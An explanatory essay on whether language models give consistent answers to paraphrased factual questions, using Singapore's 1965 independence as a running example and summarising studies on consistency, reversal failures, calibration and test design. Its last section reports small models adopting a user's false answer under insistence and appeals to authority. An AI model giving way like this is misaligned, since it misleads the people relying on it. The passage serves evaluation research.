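In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) give the most direct evidence that varied training text matters. They trained models on biographies of invented people, so they controlled every sentence in which a fact appeared. They then trained the models to answer questions about some of these people and tested them on the others. Models that had seen only one version of each biography could reproduce the text but failed nearly all the questions. When each person had several biographies with different wording and sentence order, the models answered most of the questions correctly.

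Allen-Zhu and Li also examined the models' internal numbers. When the training biographies were varied, the numbers at a person's name already encoded facts such as the birthplace. Otherwise, the facts depended on other words in the memorized text, which a question doesn't repeat. This fits the sequence that Geva and colleagues describe, because a model can't retrieve a fact from a name if training never linked the two. Rewriting only some people's biographies also made facts about the others easier to extract, so the models partly learned a general way of storing facts. However, the experiment compares statements with questions, not differently worded questions with each other. It therefore supports the explanation but doesn't measure how much of the inconsistency in ordinary models the explanation accounts for.

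Later results with a commercial model support this. In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) asked GPT-3.5 in five languages for writers' birth years and the locations of companies' headquarters. The model usually did relatively better when the question was in the language of the writer's or company's country. For Dutch writers, its accuracy in Dutch was almost four percentage points above its average across all five languages. The training data presumably contained more about these writers in Dutch, and some of what the model learned from it didn't carry over to the other languages.

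Singapore's independence should be less exposed to this problem than an obscure fact, because so many texts give the year in so many ways, but more text doesn't guarantee consistent answers. Elazar and colleagues point out that ordinary training rewards a model for predicting the next word in whatever text it is given. If Wikipedia and Reddit contradict each other on a fact, a model can do well by giving Wikipedia's answer in text that reads like Wikipedia and Reddit's answer in text that reads like Reddit. A formal question and a casual one about Singapore's independence might then get different years, although there is no evidence that they do.

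Among versions of RoBERTa trained on between one million and one billion tokens, the share of facts that a model got right under every pattern rose from 2.8% to 18.0% as the amount of training text increased. Most of that increase came between 100 million and one billion tokens. Pairwise consistency didn't rise as steadily, and was higher for the model trained on the least text than for the next two. That model was also much smaller than the rest, so the comparison can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of training text.

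### Facts learned in one direction

Recall can also depend on the order in which the training text presents a fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained models on statements about invented people, such as one saying that a named person composed a certain piece of music. The models could give the description when given the name, but when given the description, they were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

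The models could reverse a statement given in the prompt but failed when they had to recall it from their weights, so the problem isn't an inability to reason about identity. Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reduced the problem by also training models on text with the word order reversed but names kept intact. This suggests the failure results from training in one direction and isn't a fixed limit of this kind of model.

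The reversal curse shows that a model can store a fact in a form that lets it answer some questions but not others, even when a person would say they test the same knowledge. It can't by itself explain why a model misses one of the eight equivalent wordings in the Singapore set, because all eight name the country and ask for the year. It would matter more for a question that describes Singapore and asks for its name.

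### Competing answers and surface cues

Many wrong answers are closely related to the right one. Ohmer and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 who had won medals in the Olympic downhill race, then had it paraphrase the question template and asked again. Answers to the two wordings matched 61.5% of the time, compared with 88.9% when the researchers repeated the original wording, so randomness explains only part of the disagreement. In nearly all the mismatches, the model named a different athlete, usually one who had won another medal in the same race or had won another competition.

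This is the closest published parallel to a model that switches between answering 1965 and 1963. The 88.9% suggests that, for each wording, one answer was usually much more likely than the others. The paraphrase seems to have changed which answer that was, which is a stronger effect than changing the choice between two equally likely answers. But all 117 downhill questions shared one paraphrased template, so one phrase that happened to work badly could account for much of the drop.

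The same researchers found that GPT-3.5 was always more consistent on questions it had answered correctly, and that the difference was greater across wordings than across repeats of the same wording. They take this as a sign that the model often learns the right answer separately for each form of a question. Correct answers learned separately would still match, while separate mistakes usually differ, so consistency on correct answers is weaker evidence of a single stored fact than it looks. Another possible explanation is that, for well-known facts, the right answer leads the alternatives by a wider margin. The results don't show which explanation is correct.

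A surface cue is a word or pattern that tends to go with an answer without establishing it. Hagström and colleagues found that consistency differed between facts whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as "Nokia N9 produced by Nokia", and facts where it doesn't. A model can answer the first kind by copying a word, but it doesn't always do so. Elazar and colleagues report that BERT-large named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in all three wordings they show, so another association was stronger than the word "Yahoo" in the product's name.

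For Singapore, words such as "former colony" could be the cue behind the lucky guesses that the control questions help to expose.

If a benchmark question was in a model's training data, its exact wording can also act as a cue. Rewording should then often make correct answers wrong and rarely make wrong answers correct. Faghih and colleagues argue against this as the full explanation because models also correct their mistakes after rewording. The balance of gains and losses varies by model. For GPT-4.1, they were about equal on SimpleQA, as the previous section showed, while GPT-4o's figures imply that it lost about 66 correct answers and gained about 30. Memorized questions could have contributed to that difference, but so could GPT-4o's tendency to decline more of the reworded questions.

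Some apparent inconsistency comes from the task itself. ParaRel's list of possible birthplaces includes both Glasgow and Scotland, so a model can give two true answers and still count as inconsistent. Hagström and colleagues found that such overlaps affected consistency too. A question that asks only for a year avoids this problem.

### Different internal states, same answer

If a model treats paraphrases as different questions, the difference might be visible in its internal numbers. Elazar and colleagues took the numbers that BERT produced at the blank, just before it chose an answer, and used a program to group them. The groups mostly followed the wording of the sentence rather than its subject. The numbers for a sentence about one country's capital were generally closer to those for a sentence in the same pattern about another country's capital than to those for a paraphrase about the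 same country.

Across relations, the strength of this grouping had almost no correlation with consistency, except in one version of BERT, so the grouping isn't a simple explanation for inconsistency. It appeared even in the example the researchers plotted, the capital relation, on which BERT-large is highly consistent. Most of the numbers apparently encode things about the sentence that don't affect the answer, and only a small part of them determines which city or year the model gives.

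Faghih and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that a model represents equivalent questions in different regions of its internal space and so retrieves the fact by different routes. The ParaRel result shows that the distance between two wordings is not enough to predict a failure. A convincing test would have to change the part of the model that carries the answer and show that the year the model gives also changes.

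### Remedies as tests of the explanations

An explanation gains support if acting on it makes answers more stable. The most direct attempt is to train for agreement. Elazar and colleagues added a penalty to BERT's training that grows when two patterns produce different probabilities for the possible answers. If $Q_n$ is the set of probabilities after pattern $n$, the penalty is

$$L_c = \sum_{n<m} \big[ D_{KL}(Q_n \,\|\, Q_m) + D_{KL}(Q_m \,\|\, Q_n) \big],$$

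where $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are identical. They trained the smaller BERT on three relations, such as the original language of a work, while continuing its normal training on the same sentences. Then they tested it on 25 other relations.

| Training | Accuracy, original pattern | Pairwise consistency | All-wordings accuracy |
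|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| Normal training and penalty | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Normal training only | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
| Penalty only | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |

More than half of the gain in all-wordings accuracy came from further training on sentences that stated facts in several ways, without the penalty. This is consistent with the case for varied text, although some of the gain may come from BERT getting used to ParaRel's short sentences. The model trained only to give the same answer across wordings (last row) did so much more often, but it was right less often than the baseline that always gives the most common answer. BERT's gains from the full method did not extend to paraphrased questions from SQuAD, a reading test.

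Choi tried something similar with modern chat models. During training, each model received a question and a paraphrase of it, and had to restate the question, write its own paraphrase and check that the answer stayed the same. All three models became more accurate and consistent on general knowledge. The average standard deviation across wordings fell from 0.22 to 0.16 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.16 to 0.14 for Mistral 7B and from 0.139 to 0.132 for Qwen3 4B.

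Choi selected questions on which Llama was inconsistent, so almost any change to that model would probably have improved its score. The smaller gains of the other two models are probably a better guide. On mathematics, Llama became more consistent but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%, while Mistral became more accurate but slightly less consistent. Choi also compared the trained models with untrained ones, so the results don't show whether the paraphrases helped or whether any practice on such questions would have done the same.

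Hagström and colleagues separated finding a fact from using it by controlling the evidence given to Atlas, a model that retrieves 20 passages before answering. Normally, its answers to differently worded patterns agreed 74% of the time. Agreement rose to 79% when the researchers gave it the same relevant passages for every pattern, and fell to about 60% when they gave it the same irrelevant passages. Differences in what the model retrieved therefore caused some of the disagreement, but most of it remained when the evidence was identical, so the wording still affected how the model used the passages.

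Longer reasoning helps most when the model has the relevant knowledge but tends toward a wrong answer. With written-out working, the 32-billion-weight Qwen 3 model in the first study by Faghih and colleagues raised its all-wordings accuracy on TruthfulQA from 44.1% to 69.8%. The runs with working covered 275 questions instead of 388, but the score would still be nearly 50% if the model had failed all the missing ones. On SimpleQA, none of the six Qwen models got more than 1.6% of the questions right under every wording, with or without working. Reasoning can't recover a date that the model never learned. For Singapore it might help considerably, because a model that first writes out what happened in 1959, 1963 and 1965 can compare those events with the question before giving a year.

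Self-paraphrasing tests whether a model can reword a question in a way that helps it recall the fact. As the section on scoring showed, GPT-3.5's gain came with a large increase in wrong answers. The SimpleQA results for all seven models suggest why. The last column gives the share of attempted questions that each model got right, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Correct, before → after | Declined, before → after | Correct when attempted, before → after |
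|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 51.3% → 19.4% | 19% → 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 10.6% → 8.0% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 53.6% → 62.7% | 45% → 49% |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 56.7% → 40.2% | 9% → 10% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 95.3% → 87.2% | 21% → 16% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 97.2% → 77.1% | 17% → 5% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 49.0% → 19.7% | 5% → 5% |

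All six models that gave more correct answers with self-paraphrasing also declined fewer questions. GPT-4o, the only model that gave fewer correct answers, declined more. Self-paraphrasing therefore seems to have mainly changed how often the models attempted an answer. If it had made stored facts easier to retrieve, the share of correct answers among attempted questions should have risen too, but it clearly rose only for GPT-4o. This comparison is imperfect because a model that attempts more questions probably attempts harder ones. Still, some of the added correct answers may be ones the model would have given to the original wording if it had not declined.

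## What a full set of correct answers supports

Suppose the model answers 1965 to all eight equivalent wordings. Without further argument, this shows only that it gave the right year for every wording on the list that day, with those settings and no tools. Most people will want to conclude more, either that the model will give other users the right year too or that it knows when Singapore became independent. Both conclusions depend on assumptions that can't be checked from the eight replies.

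### From eight wordings to all wordings

Let $p$ again be the share of equivalent wordings on which the model fails, now counting each wording as often as people write it, so that a run of $n$ independent random wordings is perfect with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving for $p$ gives

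$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a model correctly answers every wording in a random sample, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is 31% for eight wordings, 14% for 20 and just under 5% for 59. A bound below 1% requires 299 wordings.

The 31% is roughly the highest failure rate that eight successes leave open, not an estimate of the model's actual rate, which may be zero. A tester who began by treating every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely would now expect a rate of $1/(n+2)$, or 10%. A tester who also considered how famous the date is would expect a much lower rate, but mostly because of the date's fame rather than the eight replies.

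The calculation also assumes that the wordings are a random sample of what users write. The Singapore set and the published sets are not, and few people outside the AI companies have the logs of real messages needed to draw one. Faghih and colleagues point out that people phrase questions differently depending on their language proficiency, cultural background and dialect, so an overall failure rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. If the model always fails on the phrasing used by 5% of users and never on anyone else's, a random sample of eight wordings will include none from that group 66% of the time.

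### Wordings that succeed or fail together

Three of the eight questions are almost the same, because two of them repeat the base question, one with added chatter and the other with typing errors. A model that answers the base question correctly will probably answer the other two correctly as well, so the three together provide less evidence than three unrelated wordings would.

To put a number on this, imagine that many people each write $n$ wordings, and let $r$ be the correlation between the outcomes of two wordings by the same person. If a single outcome has variance $v$, the average of one person's $n$ outcomes has variance

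$$\frac{v}{n}\,\big[1 + (n-1)r\big].$$

Independent wordings would have a variance of $v$ divided by their number. The $n$ related wordings are therefore worth as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. The table gives this effective number and the upper bound that follows from it. The bounds for related wordings are rough, because the formula matches variances and not the chance of a perfect run.

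| Wordings | Independent ($r = 0$) | Slightly related ($r = 0.1$) | Strongly related ($r = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 (31%) | 4.7 (47%) | 1.8 (81%) |
| 20 | 20 (14%) | 6.9 (35%) | 1.9 (79%) |
| 59 | 59 (5%) | 8.7 (29%) | 2.0 (78%) |

If the results for one person's wordings have a correlation of 0.5, twenty of them provide about as much evidence as two independent wordings, and adding more by the same person would not raise that above two. Eight wordings by eight different people are likely to be better evidence than fifty by one person.

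A perfect run gives no information about $r$, because a correlation describes how outcomes vary together and here they don't vary at all. A model that fails on 2.75% of wordings independently gets all eight right 80% of the time, and so does a model that fails on 20% but always passes or fails all eight of a person's wordings together. A tester who sees eight correct answers therefore can't tell which model produced them.

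Estimating $r$ requires some wrong answers. The tester could collect wordings from several people, give them to a weaker model that sometimes answers 1963, and check whether two wordings by the same person both get wrong answers more often than two by different people. The result might not apply to the stronger model, but it would be better than assuming that $r$ is zero.

### One fact or many

Adding more wordings of the Singapore question still tests only one fact. With a sample of one, the same formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the share of facts the model gets wrong, and even that assumes the tester picked this fact at random. To show that the model fails on fewer than 5% of some class of facts, the tester would need to draw 59 facts at random from that class, and the model would need to answer all of them correctly.

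In a test of many facts with several wordings each, the margin of error should be based on the facts and not on the individual answers. This is called clustering by fact. If $A_q$ is the share of wordings answered correctly for fact $q$, $\bar{A}$ is the average of these shares and $N$ is the number of facts, the standard error of the average is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_q (A_q - \bar{A})^2}{N(N-1)}}.$$

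Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 facts right under all eight wordings and the other ten wrong under all eight. Treating the 800 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. Clustering by fact gives 3.0, which is the correct figure because the other seven wordings gave the same result as the first for every fact.

Real models are only slightly less extreme. GPT-4.1's SimpleQA scores in the first study by Faghih and colleagues imply a correlation of roughly 0.7 between the grades of two wordings of the same question, assuming the model got about half the wordings right in each mixed set, which is the average for those sets. With that correlation, eight wordings of one question give about as much information about average accuracy as 1.4 separate questions.

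### Other ways to get eight correct answers

A perfect score can also come from a flaw in the test. The table lists the most likely flaws, with a check that would reveal each one.

| Possible explanation | Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers 1965 for any former colony | Ask about Jamaica and Malaya | The reply is 1965 instead of 1962 or 1957 |
| The model guessed a year and kept to it | Ask about a dozen other former colonies | Most of the dates are wrong |
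| The system prompt or a memory feature contains the answer | Ask about "this country" with everything else unchanged | The reply is 1965 instead of a request for the country's name |
| The model searched the web | Ask about an event later than its training data | The reply is correct |
| The grader passes wrong answers | Add false replies such as "It was 1963, not 1965" | The grader marks them correct |
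| The tester dropped wordings that failed | Compare the questions with a list dated before the run | Some of the listed questions are missing |

The question about the Gambia doesn't help test the first explanation, because its correct answer is also 1965. Questions about other countries also can't show whether the model searched the web, because a search would find Jamaica's date as easily as Singapore's.

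Eight correct answers could all come from one lucky guess. Under greedy decoding, the model might settle on one year from the 1960s and give it for every wording, in which case the chance of eight correct answers is one in ten. If it instead picked a year at random for each wording, the chance would be one in a hundred million. Adding more wordings barely reduces the one-in-ten chance, but testing a few other countries does. A model that guesses separately for each of three countries from the same ten years has a one in a thousand chance of getting all three right.

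Dropping questions after the run can make a poor model look perfect. A model that fails on 30% of wordings will get all eight right only 6% of the time if the wordings are chosen without seeing the results. If the tester instead tries 20 wordings and keeps eight that the model got right, it will have enough correct answers 99.9% of the time. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because a tester who sees a wording produce 1963 may reread it and easily find something ambiguous. A dated list of wordings shows what was removed. A better check is to have someone who hasn't seen the results write a few new wordings.

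### Agreement as evidence of truth

Someone testing a model on Singapore's independence has an answer key and can check that 1965 is right. Someone without a key might still ask a question in several ways and trust the answer if it never changes. Researchers have used this idea to measure a model's confidence. For example, *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) rewords a statement five ways and uses the share of rewordings that produce the same answer as a measure of confidence. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) states the general principle that consistent responses indicate greater confidence. Experiments are needed to determine whether consistency also indicates that an answer is true.

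Consistent answers predict correct ones to some extent. Rabinovich and colleagues used PopQA-TP, their set of reworded questions, to predict, without looking at the answer key, whether a model would answer the original question correctly. They trained a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, on how similar the answers were across wordings and across ten repeats of one wording, the category of the question, and how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. The table shows how often the predictions for Flan-UL2, a Google model, were right on questions held back from training. The last column covers only the categories in which Flan-UL2 got more than 10% of the questions right.

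| Information used | All categories | Easier categories |
|---|---|---|
| None (always predict a wrong answer) | 87.4% | 69.6% |
| Agreement across wordings | 88.6% | 75.3% |
| Agreement across repeats | 89.2% | 76.9% |
| Both kinds of agreement | 90.2% | 78.1% |
| Both, plus category and popularity | 91.5% | 82.9% |

Agreement across wordings helped, but on its own it was slightly less useful than simply repeating the question, and adding it to the repeats improved the predictions by only about one percentage point. For questions about capitals, a rise of one standard deviation in agreement across wordings multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, with the other information held constant. For questions about sports it multiplied them by 1.8. (The paper labels these numbers as coefficients, but their confidence intervals only make sense if they are odds ratios.)

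Questions about religion didn't fit the pattern. All five models that Rabinovich and colleagues tested answered them fairly consistently but often incorrectly. These questions have few plausible answers, so a model that defaults to a common religion will give consistent answers whether or not it has learned the fact. Questions about years of independence have the same weakness to a lesser degree.

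More recent results also show that agreement is better for ranking answers than for estimating their accuracy. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested 16 models on a checked version of SimpleQA. Correct answers had higher agreement across paraphrases than incorrect ones in about 77% of comparisons, against 50% expected by chance. But the agreement score differed from accuracy by an average of 41 percentage points, and the researchers describe such scores as inflated. On statistics exam questions, the 77% figure fell to 55%. As in the older study, repeating one wording worked slightly better than paraphrasing. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to paraphrases that change the meaning.

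They got better results by putting a neutral sentence on the same topic before the unchanged question. For Singapore this might be "Countries have become independent in many different years." Comparing the answers with and without such sentences ranked the correct answer higher 82% of the time and reduced the gap to 17 points. The wording with chatter in the Singapore set is a crude version of this, so a tester who wants more than eight questions could add several such openings.

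Another way to deal with inflated scores is to calibrate them on questions with known answers. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calculates scores across paraphrases, then applies conformal prediction, which uses such questions to set a cut-off with a chosen error rate. The standard guarantee applies to the average over similar questions, so the method can still fail on those that a model always gets wrong in the same way.

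### Errors that don't change

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models each question once with greedy decoding and 15 more times with random sampling. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion weights, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Checking for agreement therefore catches a smaller share of larger models' mistakes. This doesn't make their agreement less trustworthy overall, because they also give more correct answers.

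A method that relies on variation between answers did no better than chance at spotting these errors, which is almost true by definition because the researchers selected errors with no variation. More surprisingly, methods that use the model's internal numbers also did worse on them. Using a second model helped. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Someone without an answer key may therefore learn more from asking another company's model than from trying one more paraphrase.

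Tan and colleagues repeated a single wording, but Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) also tried rewordings in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* They took questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and asked them again in about ten other ways, with several instructions and decoding settings. At least one attempt produced the right answer for 62% of the questions. For another 36%, every attempt was wrong and none expressed any doubt. Those wrong answers could differ from each other, so the share of questions that got the same wrong answer every time is probably lower than 36%.

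When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the 36% fell to 4%. The drop overstates the benefit, because a single expression of doubt among all the attempts was enough to remove a question from the group. Still, with little extra work, the tester can run the eight Singapore wordings again with that invitation. A model that still answers 1965 every time has passed a slightly harder test.

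The models could answer many of the questions correctly under only a few wordings. For the typical question of this kind, only about 13% to 17% of the paraphrases led to the right answer. If a model is right 15% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all eight wordings wrong 27% of the time. A user who saw eight wrong answers might conclude that the model lacks the fact, even though another wording would have produced it.

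A model can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) started with questions that a model had answered correctly in every repeated trial. They then added an opening, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers that resulted. In 10% to 40% of these, the model's certainty was above the level that best separated right answers from wrong ones. These confident errors also overlapped between openings more than chance would explain. With Llama on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the overlap between two different openings was 27%, compared with about 4% for random selections of the same number of errors.

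The opening in that experiment is longer than the remark about a neighbourhood quiz in the Singapore set, but a user might write either. Eight correct answers therefore can't rule out that the model would confidently answer 1963 after some other harmless introduction. Whether it still answers correctly after openings meant to mislead is a separate question.

### What "knows" could mean

In the least demanding sense, a model knows a fact if it can give the right answer to at least one wording of the question. Any-wording accuracy measures this kind of knowledge, which Kim and colleagues call accessible. By this definition, the first reply of "1965" is enough, and the other seven only make it less likely that the model was guessing at random.

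"Knows" could also mean that the information is stored in the model, whatever the model answers. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested this by steering the model, which means altering its internal numbers while it answers. Steering shouldn't be able to supply a fact that the model never learned. It corrected up to 22% of the errors on questions that the model had earlier answered correctly, but less than 8% on questions that it had consistently failed. A model can therefore store a fact and still answer wrongly. In the Singapore example, the answers match the stored fact, and once the tester has ruled out leaks and guesses, a closed-book answer of 1965 must come from something in the weights.

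Most users probably mean something more practical, that they can rely on the model to give the right year when asked. A full set of correct answers supports this meaning best, and more wordings and more varied ones strengthen the support. Correct answers to eight related wordings make it reasonable to expect 1965 from the next ordinary question, but they can't show that failures are rare.

A person who knows that Singapore became independent in 1965 can usually do more than repeat the year, because the belief affects what they say about other things. Xu and colleagues build this into their measure of belief. They distinguish an isolated memorized answer from a structured belief, which fits with the model's answers to related questions. If $\hat{p}^*$ is the share of correct answers to the main question and $\hat{p}_1, \dots, \hat{p}_m$ are the shares for $m$ related questions, the score is

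$$S = \hat{p}^* \prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat{p}_i^{\,1/m}.$$

The score is the geometric mean of the model's accuracy on the related questions. If a model always gives the right year for Singapore's independence, always gets two related questions right and gets two others right half the time, its score is about 0.71. If it never answers one of the related questions correctly, its score is zero, which seems harsh if that question is obscure. But among facts that the models had answered correctly every time, they were more often correct about those with high scores when the researchers added misleading context, so the score measures something that repeating the question doesn't.

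The eight Singapore wordings supply only $\hat{p}^*$. To learn anything about the rest, the tester could ask whether Singapore could sign treaties as a sovereign state in 1964. A model that answers yes after giving 1965 eight times can state the date but isn't using it to answer this question.

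## What paraphrases of one question leave untested

Rewording the Singapore question changes only how someone asks for the date. People also draw conclusions from the date, dispute it, need it in the middle of a longer text, or ask for it in Malay. Researchers have tested all of these uses with other facts, mostly in separate studies and often on small models.

### Related facts

Two questions would test whether a model can use the date. The answer to "Was Singapore a sovereign state in 1964?" is no, because Singapore was then part of Malaysia. The answer to "How long was Singapore part of Malaysia?" is just under 23 months, which also requires the date of the merger. A wrong length is hard to interpret because it could come from a wrong merger date or bad arithmetic. The answer about 1964 is easy to guess, so the tester should also ask about 1966, when the answer is yes. A model that always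 says yes or always says no will then get one of the two wrong.

The score from the previous section, which Xu and colleagues call neighbour-consistency belief, rests on a comparison between a structured belief and an isolated memorized fact. If a model gets everything right, Bayes' rule gives roughly

$$\frac{P(\text{structured} \mid \text{all right})}{P(\text{isolated} \mid \text{all right})} \approx \frac{P(\text{related answers right} \mid \text{structured})}{P(\text{related answers right} \mid \text{isolated})} \times \frac{P(\text{structured})}{P(\text{isolated})}.$$

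A model that guesses on eight yes-or-no questions will get them all right about once in 256 tries, while a model with a structured belief will nearly always do so. Eight correct answers would therefore multiply the odds that the model has a structured belief rather than guessing by about 256.

The assumption that a model without a structured belief must guess is weak. The model could have memorized eight separate sentences about Singapore, including one that says it was part of Malaysia from 1963 to 1965, and gotten a perfect score without connecting them. This seems quite possible for such a famous event. A correct answer to a question that few texts answer directly, such as whether Singapore could have cast its own vote at the United Nations in 1964, would be better evidence of a structured belief.

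Wrong answers are more informative. In one of the paper's examples, a model answered in every sample that the Belfast and Moosehead Lake Railroad began in Belfast, in Waldo County, Maine. But when the researchers asked it separately whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it said no. After they added a passage placing another stop, Burnham Junction, in the county, the model changed its original answer to Burnham Junction.

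Xu and colleagues tested how common such reversals are, using 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights had answered correctly in 30 out of 30 samples. They showed the model an invented discussion in which other AI systems all gave the same plausible wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. All 30 samples used the same wording, so facts that the model also gets right when the question is reworded might hold up better. A Singapore version of the test would show the model a discussion in which several other systems answer 1963 before its turn.

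The same paper reports a much milder result from a later test on the same model. With other systems again giving unanimous wrong answers, accuracy was 62% for facts with low neighbour scores and 81% for facts with high ones. These figures exclude refusals, which might explain part of the difference, but the paper doesn't reconcile them with the 33.8%.

When the researchers added one piece of misleading material from another system, the four models they tested kept an accuracy of 71% to 77% on the lowest-scoring 35% of facts and 81% to 88% on the highest-scoring 35%. However, the high-scoring facts were also more popular, with a median popularity of about 7 out of 10, as rated by another language model, against about 4 for the low-scoring ones. Popularity could therefore explain some of the difference. Isolating the effect of the related facts would require comparing equally popular facts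 with different scores.

Asking a model to reconsider its answer in a second turn usually reduced the damage. Asking it to write out its working was less dependable. On the low-scoring facts, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 74.0% to 68.1% when it wrote out its working, but rose to 76.7% when it reconsidered.

### Facts added by training

A developer could also train a model to pass a paraphrase test. Xu and colleagues did something close to this with 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B had got wrong. They trained one copy of the model on 10,000 reworded question-and-answer pairs, about 100 for each fact, and another on questions and answers that drew on supporting information. The last row of the table shows their own remedy.

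| Training | Correct when asked directly | Correct with misleading context |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 6.4% |
| Reworded questions and answers | 92.4% | 30.9% |
| Questions and answers with supporting information | 85.4% | 33.4% |
| Same answer whatever the context | 93.0% | 60.6% |

The copy trained on rewordings appears to have learned the facts until someone adds misleading text. On facts that Qwen2.5-32B already knew, similar pressure left accuracy between 74% and 87%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the researchers selected the known facts for perfect consistency. Still, the gap is large, and it fits the earlier studies they cite as evidence that newly trained beliefs are generally more brittle than those from a model's original training.

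Their remedy starts with two copies of the model trained on rewordings. One copy stays fixed and receives only the question. The other receives the question after a passage of text, either about related facts or taken from general web pages, and training adjusts its probabilities until they match those of the fixed copy. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Elazar and colleagues used to make BERT's predictions consistent across wordings rather than contexts.

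The paper reports that this reduces brittleness by about 30%, but the table implies that the loss of accuracy shrank by 38% to 47%, depending on the comparison. The 30% figure is probably the gain in percentage points over the model trained on rewordings.

I would not read the gain as proof of a better-connected belief.

The method trains a model to ignore text before the question, and the test puts its misleading text there. The remedied copy was also trained on about twice as many examples as the others. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the same method could protect a false belief against a true correction. A model trained this way to answer 1963 would presumably be harder to correct.

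### Contradiction in conversation

In 2024, agreement across paraphrases looked like a fairly good sign that a model would keep its answer. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, asked six models seven paraphrases of each question. They defined memory strength as the negative entropy of the answers, so a score of zero means that all seven answers agree. One different answer lowers the score to about −0.41 (with natural logarithms), so their strongest group, from −0.25 to 0, contains only unanimous answers.

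The researchers then showed each model a short statement in favour of a different answer. Models kept their own answer more often when their memory was stronger. GPT-4 kept its answer on almost half of the questions in Natural Questions, which are mostly about well-known subjects. Several paraphrases of the contrary statement were more persuasive than the same statement repeated, so varied wording also makes false evidence more effective.

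Li and colleagues regard keeping the old answer as a fault, because a system that looks things up should follow the document it finds, while Xu and colleagues regard it as a strength. Which view is right depends on whether the new statement is true, and that can't be determined from how strongly the model remembers the old answer.

*Knowledge After Collapse* tests resistance to false corrections more directly. A question counted only if the model had answered both the original wording and a paraphrase correctly. The user then contradicted the model, asserted a particular false answer, insisted on it and finally appealed to an authority. The researchers stopped this pressure as soon as the model adopted the false answer. They then asked each follow-up question in a separate continuation of the conversation, so that one couldn't influence another. The table shows six of the eight small models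 in the main study. The last two columns cover only the cases where the model gave in.

| Model | Adopted the false answer | Correct again, same conversation | Correct again, new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 89.7% | 54.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55.4% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 95.9% | 10.8% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.8% | 8.0% | 89.0% |
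| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 51.7% | 83.3% | 91.1% |

These models adopted a user's false answer even after answering two wordings of the question correctly. They gave most of the correct answers again in a new conversation, so adopting a false answer doesn't mean a model has lost the fact. The rate at which a model gives in also doesn't show whether it recovers within the same conversation. Llama 3.2 3B went along with the user almost every time and then usually failed to recover. Qwen 3.5 4B gave in nearly as often but almost always gave the right answer when asked again.

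The new conversation also changed the wording, by telling the model to answer independently, from its own knowledge. To separate the two effects, the researchers took 46 of Llama 3.2 3B's failures and varied the earlier conversation while keeping the final question the same. The model answered 16 correctly after the full conversation and 42 after only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement, so the history itself affected its answers. The differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models were not statistically reliable.

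All the models in the table are small, with at most nine billion weights. On 78 questions that all three Qwen models could answer, the largest adopted the false answer 44.9 percentage points less often than the smallest. The paper also examined 87 cases in which six larger models, with 20 to 120 billion weights, adopted a false answer. They gave the right answer again in 79 cases in the same conversation and in 75 in a new one, so starting a new conversation had no general benefit. These results don't show how often the leading models of 2026 adopt false answers.

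The wording of the contradiction also matters. When the researchers replaced their standard one-turn contradiction with twelve others, the average rate of adopting the false claim fell by 13 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. A tester who wants to know whether a model keeps answering 1965 when contradicted therefore needs to paraphrase the contradiction as well as the question.

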